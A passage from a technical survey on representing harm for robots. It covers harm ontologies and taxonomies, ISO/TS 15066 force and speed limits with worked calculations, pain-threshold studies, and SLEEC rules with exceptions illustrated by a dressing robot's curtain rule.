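The vocabulary is broad enough to cover very simple machines. Houghtaling and colleagues suggest that one could describe an industrial robot that stops when it detects movement in its work area as choosing plans under a duty-based ethics. Even if that description is right, the robot would contain no knowledge of injury, or even of people.

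Neither overview names harm, injury or hazard among the standard's concepts. The closest concept is the effect of a norm violation, which the ontology links to the agent and the action that caused it. Suppose a robot delivers two doses an hour late, one of vitamins and one of insulin. Both deliveries violate the same norm, and the ontology does not distinguish them unless a designer adds classes for what happened to the patients. The working group has since started a companion project on risk, P7007.1. According to IEEE (2021), the project is meant to help people understand the potential harms of an AI system, physical or otherwise, and their sources.

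### The flood example

Houghtaling and colleagues show how to apply the standard with a robot that advises human teams during floods. Two norms limit what it may recommend. It is obligatory to send emergency services to an area at high risk of flooding, and it is forbidden to evacuate people into an unsafe area. The researchers add classes for the robot's plans and actions, along with a few facts about a place called Wobegon, which has the property "high risk". They then write each norm as a rule. In simplified form, the prohibition is:

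Area(a) ∧ HasProperty(a, unsafe) ∧ Destination(x, a) ∧ Constrains(n, x) → Activated(n) ∧ Disabled(x)

Here a is an area, x is the action of evacuating people, and n is the norm against unsafe evacuation. Suppose the team wants to move Wobegon's residents to a school in the next valley, and someone has labelled that valley unsafe. The valley is the evacuation's destination and the norm constrains the evacuation, so all the conditions hold. The reasoner infers that the norm is active and the evacuation is disabled, so the robot will not recommend it.

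The inference is correct, but the difficult part was labelling the valley unsafe, which someone had already done. The rule includes nothing about the depth of the water, the strength of the current, the state of the bridge or the residents. Knee-deep water may be passable for a fit adult and deadly for someone in a wheelchair, so treating "unsafe" as a fixed property of the valley has the same defect as treating "dangerous" as a fixed property of scissors. A harm ontology would have to derive the label from facts about the water and the people.

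The two norms also depend on different labels. "High risk" triggers the obligation to send help, while only "unsafe" triggers the prohibition, and Houghtaling and colleagues describe no rule that derives one label from the other. Without such a rule, the robot could recommend evacuating people into an area where it was also sending rescuers. The prohibition would also allow evacuation into an unlabelled area, just as a button battery passes when nobody has linked it to swallowing.

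If every area within reach is unsafe, the rule disables every evacuation and leaves people where they are, even if staying is worse. The standard has a category for such cases, "ethical dilemma", which covers conflicts between norms and situations where no option is clearly acceptable. This label does not resolve them, and the standard deliberately prescribes no particular norms or ethical theories. That is sensible for a document that must serve many countries and applications, but a designer who adopts the standard must still make all the moral decisions.

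### What gets lost between formal languages

The working group wrote the standard's axioms in the Common Logic Interchange Format (CLIF), a notation for first-order logic. First-order logic can express general statements about any number of things and the relations between them, but no program can work out, for every set of such statements, whether a given conclusion follows. OWL DL, a restricted form of the web ontology language OWL, allows fewer kinds of statement so that a reasoner will always reach an answer, though perhaps slowly.

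Houghtaling and colleagues expect many designers to be more familiar with OWL, so the working group also translated the standard into OWL. The standard's concepts and relationships have OWL equivalents, but some of its axioms do not, so the translation is approximate. A robot using the OWL version could therefore accept a description that the original axioms rule out, without reporting an error.

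OWL causes some of the trouble because its relations connect only two things at a time. In the standard, "consents to" relates three things, as when a patient consents to share a record with a hospital. A designer working in OWL has to create an extra item, such as "consent no. 17", and link it separately to the patient, the record and the hospital.

The rule for dangerousness in a harm graph would have the same problem, because it relates a person, an object and a kind of exposure. It also requires the same person, exposure and harm to recur across several conditions, which OWL axioms cannot express in general. SWRL, the rule language that Houghtaling and colleagues use for the flood norms, can express this. But adding SWRL rules freely to OWL removes the guarantee that the reasoner will finish, so tools usually apply the rules only to individuals named in the data. If a robot infers from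 a locked bathroom door that someone is inside, it has no name for that person, so a rule about scalding water may never apply to them.

### Lists of harms

Incident databases need a list of harms so that people can sort reports consistently. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework for this from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, whose staff had already annotated about 100 incidents. Under the framework, an AI harm requires an entity that suffers, a harm that happened or could have happened, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The framework uses a "but for" test to establish the link, which is the simplest of the tests used in formal definitions of harming.

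Hoffmann and Frase apply the test to two accidents. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after maintenance. They do not count this as an AI harm. They do count a 2018 accident in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its software struggled to classify people crossing outside a crosswalk. This boundary is useful for compiling statistics about AI, but a robot designer cannot adopt it, because a heavy robot that rolls down a ramp with its brakes off can injure people whether or not its software was involved.

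The framework divides harms into tangible ones, which an outsider can observe and verify, and intangible ones. The annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In October 2020, for example, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress. When CSET adapted the framework to a public database of AI incidents, it stopped trying to separate intangible harms that had happened from those that might happen. This makes intangible harms hard to turn into requirements, because a tester will struggle to show that a robot prevented a harm if annotators cannot agree whether it occurred.

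For tangible harms, CSET's version for the database adds a useful category, the near miss. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the fault is still worth recording because it could injure someone later. Near misses logged by a household robot could reveal an overlooked hazard before anyone got hurt.

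Khan and Prithula's much longer taxonomy has more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories. Five categories cover harms to things outside the individual, such as ecosystems and infrastructure, and six cover harms to individuals. A separate classification has seven classes of victim: individuals (including the dead), groups, institutions, non-human life, natural systems, built systems, and abstract things such as trust and democratic norms.

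The length of the list is misleading for a robot designer, because few of the types cover physical harm. Reputational and identity harms have nine types, while physical and medical harms have four. One of those four, "Bodily Harm and Injury", would cover a punctured hand, a crushed finger and a scald. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist, and Khan and Prithula suggest going through the types one by one to look for harms that an application's designers have overlooked. Designers of a robot for a family kitchen, for example, would see from the entry for loss of medical privacy that a robot with a record of a child's nut allergy could disclose it.

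Khan and Prithula also try to describe severity by how reversible a harm is and how long it lasts. Both measures are sensible, but Khan and Prithula apply them to whole categories, so a graze and a fatal injury share an entry. Their table also mistakenly lists the notes on duration in a different order from the harms, so the note beside physical or medical harm is about rebuilding infrastructure. The durations seem to be misplaced along with the notes.

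The taxonomy gives some support for starting with bodily harm. Khan and Prithula rated how directly each of eleven ethical theories condemns each category, and physical or medical harm received the highest average, 2.91 out of 3. Their significance tests don't add to this support, because the reported statistics match a comparison of each average with zero, and no rating in the table is lower than 1.

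### How standards define harm

Safety engineers have traditionally used a shorter list, which *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) summarises as harm to human health, property and the environment. International standards such as IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems, use the same conception of harm. Harm to health has long included severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as physical injury. Safety engineers also study mental overload, for instance in pilots facing crowded cockpit displays.

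ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, follows this tradition. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it covers hazards from battery charging, robot motion, incorrect autonomous decisions and people's failure to notice the robot, but not ethical hazards. The standard also excludes toys and medical robots.

The British standard BS 8611 was written to cover ethical hazards. Winfield and Winkle's *RoboTed* (2020) quotes the definitions from its first edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which was withdrawn in March 2023. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Under these definitions the same act can be both a harm and a hazard, which is a problem for a reasoner. For example, a robot's deception of a lonely person is a harm because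 it is likely to compromise that person's well-being, but the standard lists deception as a hazard.

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. According to BSI (2023), the current edition updates the guidance on identifying ethical risks and still covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones.

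The table compares what each scheme records. The safety engineering row follows Fearnley and Habli, and the BS 8611 row describes the 2016 edition.

| Scheme | Harms | Victims | Causes | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7007, in its two overviews | None named | None named | An agent's action that violates a norm | No scale, though a legal violation can lead to a sanction |
| Traditional safety engineering | Damage to health, property or the environment | People, property and the environment | Hazards | Combined with likelihood to give risk |
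| BS 8611 | Loss of psychological, societal or environmental well-being | People, society and the environment | 20 ethical hazards and risks | Severity of exposure, combined with its frequency |
| Hutler and colleagues | Physical, financial, psychological, dignitary and cultural | Individuals, and groups that value a damaged object | Attributes of objects, matched to people's vulnerabilities | No scale, but a bumped toe is too slight to count |
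| CSET's framework (Hoffmann and Frase) | Tangible and intangible, in categories that users can extend | Any person, place or thing | The behaviour of an AI system | Left for a later version |
| Khan and Prithula | More than 66 types in eleven categories | Seven classes | Any action, event or condition | Reversibility and duration, by category |

The column for causes is the weakest. Only Hutler and colleagues connect harms to features that a camera might detect, and they describe the method but don't supply the entries. None of the schemes contains anything as detailed as a feature specification for "puncture". A designer can use them to decide which harms to consider, but then has to work out how each one happens.

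### The dispute over breadth

The schemes differ most in how much they count as harm. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual broadening of harm-related concepts. A concept creeps horizontally when people extend it to new kinds of cases and vertically when they extend it to milder cases. "Bullying", for example, used to mean intentional, repeated aggression by children against someone less powerful. It now also covers adults who shun a colleague, which is horizontal creep, and single or unintended acts, which is vertical creep.

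Fearnley and Habli argue that the same has happened to "safety" in AI. The term has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and threats to humanity's survival, and vertically to include everyday emotional well-being. They think the main reason is that AI systems can do things older machines could not, and they take no position on whether the change is an improvement overall. Hutler and colleagues propose a list of harms for robots that extends the traditional one in both directions. It adds financial and dignitary harms, which are new kinds, and emotional distress, which is often milder than the trauma that safety engineers already counted.

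Critics of the broad view worry that safety will come to mean everything. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched it to "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti similarly points out that nobody expects the American agency that protects workers from physical harm to also prevent discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. Fearnley and Habli add that lumping safety together with other good qualities can hide trade-offs between them and let developers pass off general improvements as safety improvements.

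On the other side, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called in 2023 for an expansive definition that reflects the variety of harms AI already causes. Hutler and colleagues argue for a similar breadth in robotics, citing research in which nursing-home residents became as attached to AIBO, a robotic dog, as to a living one. A robot can emotionally harm people who are attached to it, and a purely physical ontology would omit that harm.

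*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to look for such injuries. It adapts a safety engineering technique in which participants apply guide words such as "more", "late" and "opposite" to each function of a machine. In a trial with Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, one function was to detect from someone's activity and expression that they might be lonely, and to offer a video call with a relative. Participants asked what would happen if Ari did this more than the user expected, or had the opposite effect. They identified eleven ethical hazards for this function, two of which were missing from BS 8611.

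One hazard was erosion of confidence. If Ari keeps suggesting that people are lonely when they are not, they may begin to doubt their own feelings. The other was that Ari may change what people associate with socialising by presenting it as a remedy for feeling bad. Both are plausible, but the five researchers were the only participants, and they imagined the hazards without observing any users. The trial is better evidence that BS 8611 is incomplete than that these harms are common.

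### What each choice costs a designer

A narrow definition of harm that covers only bodily injury can miss psychological harm. A robot arm that repeatedly swings towards someone's face and stops a centimetre short satisfies every numerical limit on contact, and its behaviour would not count as harm in an ontology of bodily injuries. Yet the person may be too frightened to stay in the room. According to the abstract of the 2016 edition of BS 8611, on StandICT.eu, most physical hazards bring psychological ones through fear and stress. A designer who adopts the narrow definition would have to cover fear elsewhere in the specification or risk omitting it.

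A broad definition makes harm difficult to measure. Winfield and Winkle point out that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as excessive trust in a robot, and that the risk may vary between cultures. They advise designers to involve a wide range of potential users and to consult psychologists and social scientists. This is good advice, but following it for every new entry in the ontology takes a lot of work.

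Detecting emotional harm can itself cause harm, unlike measuring the force at a robot's gripper. Ari has to monitor a person's face and movements to notice that they are lonely. Menon and colleagues list loss of privacy among the resulting hazards, and they suggest that people may start to see their own expressions as a problem if the robot keeps reacting to them. A robot that monitors people more closely to avoid distressing them could therefore add to the harms it is meant to prevent.

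The more kinds of harm an ontology contains, the more often they conflict. If a patient refuses medicine, a robot that recognises only bodily harm has to consider only the effect of the missed dose. If it also recognises dignitary harm, pressing the patient to take the medicine counts as a harm too, and the designer must supply a way to decide which matters more. Leaving dignitary harm out of the ontology does not improve the robot's behaviour, because the conflict exists either way.

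Designers can reduce part of the difficulty by considering harms that the robot itself doesn't have to detect. Winfield and Winkle assess an imaginary robot teddy bear with a camera, a chatbot and a function that lets parents watch and speak through it. They rate its physical risks, tripping and overheating batteries, as medium. They rate several non-physical risks as high, including the risk that a child confides in the bear, believing that nobody else can hear, because she cannot tell when her parents are listening. Their remedies don't require the bear to sense emotions. The bear could
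limit long play sessions by announcing that it needs to sleep, and its chatbot could avoid language that suggests feelings. To keep parents from relying on the bear as a child minder, they suggest removing the function that lets parents watch and speak through it.

With this approach, designers can use a broad checklist while the robot's own ontology contains a much shorter list of harms. It works for harms that come from a predictable feature of the product, such as a chatbot that claims to like the child. It works less well when the harm depends on the situation, as when a robot reads out a medical reminder in front of visitors. The robot then needs some way to recognise the situation, even if it only checks whether anyone else is in the room.

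An ontology restricted to bodily harm still needs a threshold for what counts as harm. Hutler and colleagues say that a bumped toe does not qualify, whereas CSET's version for the incident database counts any injury, even scraped skin. Each threshold suits its purpose, since recording scrapes in a database has little downside, but a robot that stopped work to avoid every possible scrape would be of little use. The right threshold also depends on the person. Fearnley and Habli observe that concern for vulnerable people is one reason definitions of harm now include milder effects. Instead of lowering the threshold for everyone, a designer can use a harm graph to record that a knock that barely bruises Anna could break her grandmother's wrist. The designer then needs to know how hard a knock each of them can take.

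## Turning bodily injury into limits on force, pressure and speed

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, gives engineers a method for limiting how hard a robot may hit or squeeze someone. They identify the kind of contact and the body region, look up the force and pressure at which that region starts to hurt, and calculate how fast the robot may move.

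The specification distinguishes transient contact, where the robot knocks a body part that can recoil, from quasi-static contact, where it can clamp the body part against something. It allows more force in transient contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the limit for the back of the hand as 280 newtons during the first half-second and 140 newtons after that.

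A force limit alone would let a robot push a corner into someone's hand, so there are pressure limits too. Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration* that the permitted force on a small contact area is the pressure limit multiplied by the area, up to the force limit. For a knock on the back of the non-dominant hand, they propose limits of 250 newtons and 470 newtons per square centimetre. A flat panel that hits with 100 newtons is well within both limits, but a corner with an area of 0.2 square centimetres exceeds the pressure limit at the same force, because the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre.

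### From a force limit to a speed

A robot can control its speed before a collision much more easily than the force of the collision itself. To connect them, the specification treats the body part as a spring and assumes that all the energy of the impact goes into compressing it:

μv²/2 = F²/2k

Solving for the speed gives:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
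| v | The highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the body part, in metres per second |
| F | The force limit for the body region, in newtons |
| k | The stiffness of the region, in newtons per metre of compression |
| m_H | The effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that the robot has to push out of the way |
| m_R | The effective mass of the robot: half the mass of its moving parts, plus whatever it carries |
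| μ | The reduced mass, which combines m_H and m_R and is smaller than either |

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give the values for a light arm made by Franka Emika, with an effective mass of 5.54 kg. The specification gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 per metre. The reduced mass is then 0.54 kg, and the arm may hit the hand at:

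v = 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000) ≈ 1.39 m/s

The permitted speed for contact with the hand is about walking pace. For a worker's back, the force limit rises to 420 newtons, the stiffness falls to 35 newtons per millimetre and the effective mass is 40 kg. This gives a reduced mass of 4.87 kg and a permitted speed of 1.02 m/s. The back's force limit is 50% higher than the hand's, but the robot has to move more slowly because the back's larger effective mass makes it recoil less on impact.

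The robot's weight hardly matters when it hits a free hand. If the robot were infinitely heavy, μ would equal the mass of the hand, and the permitted speed would still be 1.32 m/s. For the back, it would drop to 0.35 m/s. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) describes crash tests in which robots of 15 to 2,500 kg hit a mechanical head, and similarly reports that beyond a certain mass the potential injury depends only on speed.

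*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for twelve body regions. The table below applies the formula to nine of them, assuming the same light arm and a body part that can recoil. It uses the force limits for lasting contact, which are lower, so the speed limit for the hand is half the one above.

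| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Neck | 150 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 40 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 | 0.51 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.23 |
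| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 |

It is alarming that the neck has one of the highest permitted speeds. The formula permits a faster blow to the neck than to the chest because the neck has so little effective mass. But the physicians who advised Behrens and Pliske ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow near the nerves there could make a volunteer lose consciousness. Behrens and Pliske instead used data on the jaw muscle to estimate a limit of 60 newtons for the neck, which would lower the permitted speed to 0.27 m/s.

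A robot that can't tell which part of a person it might hit has to assume it could hit the face, so it must move slowly. At 0.15 m/s, its arm takes almost seven seconds to travel a metre. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), most methods based on contact limits also assume that contact is always possible, which keeps the robot slow even when the nearest person is far away. Some researchers therefore apply the limits only when someone is close.

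### When the hand is trapped

By the same formula, a surface behind the hand greatly lowers the permitted speed. If the hand lies against a worktop, its effective mass is practically infinite, so μ equals the mass of the robot. The permitted speed for the light arm falls from 1.39 to 0.43 m/s, or to 0.22 m/s if the arm keeps pressing. The robot therefore has to detect the worktop as well as the hand to choose the right limit.

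Many modern robot arms spring back immediately after a collision. The specification is ambiguous about how to classify this contact when the arm hits a trapped hand. Kirschner and colleagues point out that it counts as quasi-static because the hand cannot recoil, but also as transient because it is so brief. An engineer who treated it as transient could use the speed limit for a free hand.

Researchers tested four commercial robot arms against a device that measures collision forces. They didn't try the free-hand speeds because they expected forces above the device's 500-newton maximum. At the speeds they had calculated for a trapped hand, peak forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, against a limit of 280. Position made a large difference. At the same speed, one arm produced 427 newtons at 36 cm from its base and 292 newtons at 56 cm. They concluded that nobody should use the formula for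 a trapped hand.

They also concluded that it usually overestimates the force on a back, but this is less convincing. Their table gives the light arm a speed limit of 0.63 m/s, whereas the values they list give 1.02 m/s. A slower arm would hit with less force than the force limit.

The alternative is to measure every contact. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that measuring three contact points and two body parts takes more than five hours, and that someone must repeat the work whenever the robot's workplace changes. This is sometimes practical in factories, but not in a kitchen, where somebody moves a chair every day.

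Padding is a cheaper way to gain speed. Svarny and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions and found that a soft cover reduced the force of a knock by about 40%. They also extended the formula to include the energy that the cover absorbs:

v = √(F²/(kμ) + d²k_s/μ)

Here d is how far the cover can compress and k_s is its stiffness. A cover that compresses by 16 mm raises the permitted speed of a KUKA arm against a trapped hand from 0.32 to 0.43 m/s for brief contact, and from 0.16 to 0.32 m/s for lasting contact.

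### Where the pain thresholds come from

The specification's pressure limits for clamping come from a University of Mainz study that tested 100 people at 29 places on the body, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. The force limits had a weaker basis. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) explains that the committee took the preliminary limits and the stiffness values from a literature survey, and that nobody had verified them on human subjects.

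Behrens and Pliske set out to replace them. Between 2015 and 2019 they tested groups of 11 to 41 volunteers at 28 of the 29 places, leaving out the neck muscle. To test clamping, a supervisor turned a crank that pressed a rod against the volunteer's body, and the volunteer flipped a switch at the first slight pain. To test knocks, a pendulum hit the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. The researchers used a metal block 14 mm square to find the pressure limits and a foam pad to find the force limits.

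By convention, the limit is the third quartile of the measured thresholds, the value that three-quarters of them do not exceed. A knock exactly at the limit would therefore have hurt about three-quarters of the volunteers. This falls well short of "do no harm". The limit reflects a choice about tolerable risk, which a designer reading a table of force limits could easily overlook.

The new force results for clamping were close to those from Mainz, but the pressures were far lower at most places on the body. For the palm of the non-dominant hand, Behrens and Pliske found a limit of 70 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 260 from Mainz. They doubt that the Mainz figures represent real pain thresholds and recommend their own, noting that a South Korean study had obtained similar results. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found that pain began below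 the specification's limits and became unbearable only above them.

Behrens and Zimmermann warn against combining new force limits with old stiffness values. For the back of the hand, they measured a stiffness of 48 newtons per millimetre, compared with the old value of 75. The light arm may hit a free hand at 1.24 m/s if only the force limit is updated, and at about 1.55 m/s if the stiffness is updated too. For the lower back, replacing both values cuts the permitted speed from 1.02 to roughly 0.47 m/s.

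A designer cannot determine from any of this how hard a robot may knock Anna's grandmother, let alone Leo, because Behrens and Pliske accepted only healthy people of working age. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note that older people tend to have lower pain thresholds, and that younger women tend to have lower thresholds than men of the same age, but their own eleven subjects were all men.

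Lucas and colleagues pressed metal blocks 7, 14 and 24 mm wide against six places on the arm and hand, and the medium block needed the most force to cause pain at every one of them. Just above the elbow, the averages were 20, 64 and 32 newtons, respectively. They cannot yet explain why the largest block needed less force than the medium one, even though it spreads the load more. The medium block is the standard one in this research, so if the result holds up in a larger group, limits measured with it may be too high for other shapes.

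Pain is also only a proxy for injury. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which injury took about three times as much force as slight pain, so limits based on pain give healthy adults a useful margin. But the relationship between pain and injury is not fully understood, and the margin could be much smaller for someone with fragile bones or reduced feeling in their hands.

### Injury data in the robot's controller

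In *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (2012), Haddadin and colleagues started from medical descriptions of injuries and related them to the robot's mass, its speed and the shape of the part that hits the person. They built this knowledge into a "motion supervisor", a program that limits the robot's speed as it moves. For each point where the robot might hit someone, the supervisor keeps the speed within the bound for the mass and shape at that point.

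The relevant mass changes with the robot's posture, much as a punch from a straight arm has more behind it than a flick of the wrist. Engineers calculate it as follows:

1/m_u = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of movement, M describes how the robot's mass resists movement at its joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. For the light arm in one position, Kirschner and colleagues obtained 2.9 kg, about half the mass given by the specification's simpler rule. The lower mass allowed a higher speed of 0.55 m/s against a trapped hand, but the measured forces were then 347 and 413 newtons, well over the limit, so the force model was still inaccurate with a more accurate mass. Kirschner and colleagues argue for limits on quantities that the robot controls directly, as in the work by Haddadin and colleagues, because force depends on both the robot and the person.

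A harm ontology needs something close to this. A graph that links "pointed" to "puncture" lets a robot infer that scissors are dangerous to someone in their path. If the graph also linked to a curve of safe speeds for the scissors' shape and mass, the robot could calculate how slowly to carry them.

### The 2025 standard

ISO (2025) incorporated most of the 2016 specification into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. The contact limits are in an annex marked "informative", so they are guidance and not requirements in their own right. Another informative annex covers how to validate an application against them. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the final draft allowed limits on force, pressure or energy and kept the rule that counts half of the robot's mass.

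The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool and the task, can be safe for collaboration. As an example, Control Design quotes a question about whether it would be acceptable for a weak, force-limited robot to handle a knife.

The standard applies to workplaces where the people present are working adults. It excludes healthcare, household products and any place open to the public, as well as loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and molten metal. The contact formula has no term for temperature, and the standard refers to a separate document for hot surfaces.

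### Edges and points

*Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data behind the 2025 limits cover blunt contact but not edged or pointed objects. To fill part of the gap, the study used pigs' feet in place of human hands. Two earlier studies, *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) and *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), had tested blows at right angles, with the foot fixed in one and free to recoil in the other. The 2026 study added 1,080 glancing blows from an aluminium wedge, an edge and a thin sheet, at speeds of 1 to 2 m/s.

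The researchers express the limits as kinetic energy, mv²/2, which a controller can calculate before contact. In the more severe of their two test conditions, they saw no cuts or grazes below 2.68 joules with the wedge, 1.10 with the sheet and 0.78 with the edge. Right-angled blows did more damage than glancing ones, for which the energy limits were more than twice as high.

Shape makes a large difference to how fast the light arm can move within these limits. At 1.39 m/s, the speed the formula permits for a blunt blow to a free hand, the arm carries about 5.4 joules, nearly seven times the 0.78-joule threshold for the edge. It would have to slow to 0.53 m/s to stay below that threshold, and to less than 0.38 m/s for a right-angled blow.

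Even those speeds may be too high. The gentlest blow with the edge carried about 0.7 joules, so the threshold is almost at the bottom of the tested range, and the researchers call for tests at lower energies. They also warn that the figures apply only to similar contact surfaces, because the injury depends on how concentrated the energy is. The point of a pair of scissors would probably do damage with less energy. Pig skin is tough, and the researchers do not expect human hands to withstand more than it does.

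### Fear and indignity

Robot control has taken account of fear in one narrow form, the involuntary jerk people can make when a robot moves near them. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) addresses this reaction, which can itself lead to an accident, by adding a speed limit that applies when the person is less than 30 cm away and depends on the distance. The robot then moves at the lowest of three speeds: the one its task requires, the one that avoids injury and the one that avoids startling the person. This would slow an arm that keeps swinging towards someone's face, even if it always stops a centimetre short.

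Researchers can set such a limit because they can see a startled movement and vary the robot's speed and distance to find what provokes it. Distress and indignity have no comparable scale. Suppose a care robot wipes an old man's mouth in front of his visitors without asking. No sensor measures the insult, and the same wipe at the same force would have been welcome if he had asked for it. To prevent this, a designer has to write a rule about permission rather than set a numerical limit.

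## Writing requirements as rules with exceptions

A care robot that wipes an old man's mouth needs a rule to ask him first. The rule also needs exceptions, such as when he is choking and the robot should not wait for an answer. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a process for deriving such rules from principles such as autonomy and nonmaleficence. It calls them SLEEC rules because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule has a default response, often followed by "unless" clauses, called defeaters, that suspend or replace it.

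### Specifying a norm

The process rests on the philosopher Henry Richardson's idea that people apply abstract norms to individual cases by specifying them. Specifying a norm means adding detail about when, how and to whom it applies, until it gives guidance in a particular kind of case. For example, "respect autonomy" is too abstract to guide a robot in handling curtains, so people might specify it as "open the curtains when the user asks." A robot that follows this rule is still respecting autonomy.

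Townsend and colleagues stress that deriving a rule from a principle takes judgement at every step and may show that the principle itself needs revising. They start from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including nonmaleficence, justice and fidelity, and add principles from law, professional codes and cultural sources. They deliberately leave the list unranked, so nonmaleficence is one principle among several and its weight depends on the setting, whereas Hutler and colleagues treat it as the baseline for everything else.

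The process has five stages:

1. List the principles that matter for this robot in this setting.
2. Find a proxy for each principle, meaning something concrete that can stand for it, and match the proxies to the robot's capabilities. Consent and instructions, for example, are proxies for autonomy. Asking what each capability is for then produces the first rules.
3. Ask users, carers, lawyers and other experts what might go wrong if the robot followed each rule.
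4. Where two concerns conflict, decide which matters more in this setting and write the decision into the rule as a defeater.
5. Record how the new rule affects each principle and how severe any harm could be. Then return to stage 3, because the defeater may have created a new concern.

### The curtain rule

The paper's example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It has cameras, voice recognition, a speaker, a touch screen and a link to the home's automation system, and the user wears a smart watch. One of the robot's first rules comes from the principle of autonomy, with following instructions as the proxy.

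| Step | What the robot does | Better for | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | If the user asks for the curtains to be opened, it opens them | Autonomy | Privacy, if the user isn't dressed |
| Undressed exception | If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Distress exception | If the user is highly distressed, it opens them after all | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

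The distress exception exists because the undressed exception can lead the robot to refuse a simple request. The refusal may make the person very upset, which Townsend and colleagues class as a severe harm. They also suggest an exception for a dark room at night, when nobody could see in even with the curtains open.

The example is intended as a proof of concept, and its final trade-off is open to dispute. A confused person who is highly distressed at the window may be mortified an hour later to learn that the neighbours were watching. The rule at least states the trade-off in a sentence that a carer or relative can read and reject.

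### What the robot has to sense

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use a small formal language for SLEEC rules that stays close to English. It distinguishes events, which happen at a moment and start with a capital letter, from measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them. With invented names and time limits, and without the spoken explanation, the curtain rule looks like this:

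```
when OpenCurtainsRequest then OpenCurtains within 1 minute
unless userUndressed then not OpenCurtains within 10 minutes
unless userHighlyDistressed then OpenCurtains within 1 minute
```

If both exceptions apply, the last one determines the response. To evaluate the rule, the robot needs the following:

| Term | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCurtainsRequest | Event | Voice recognition or the touch screen |
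| OpenCurtains | Event | The home automation system |
| userUndressed | Measure | Cameras, with software that recognises clothing |
| userHighlyDistressed | Measure | Speech, facial expression and the smart watch |

Townsend and colleagues list what the robot's cameras can do: estimate the user's pose, follow their limbs and help assess their health. Recognising clothing isn't on the list, so the undressed exception means the robot must also be able to detect whether the user is dressed. The distress exception adds a legal requirement, because a robot that infers emotions may have to tell the user that it does. The researchers write a separate rule for this disclosure.

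Both measures also need thresholds. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) lets the user give each type of garment a score. In its example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1 and socks 0.1, and the user counts as dressed at 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, which is enough. Extra socks should not raise the total, so the algorithm ignores any score it has already counted. If a user gives tops and trousers 0.4 each, the algorithm counts only one of them and wrongly classes a fully dressed person as undressed.

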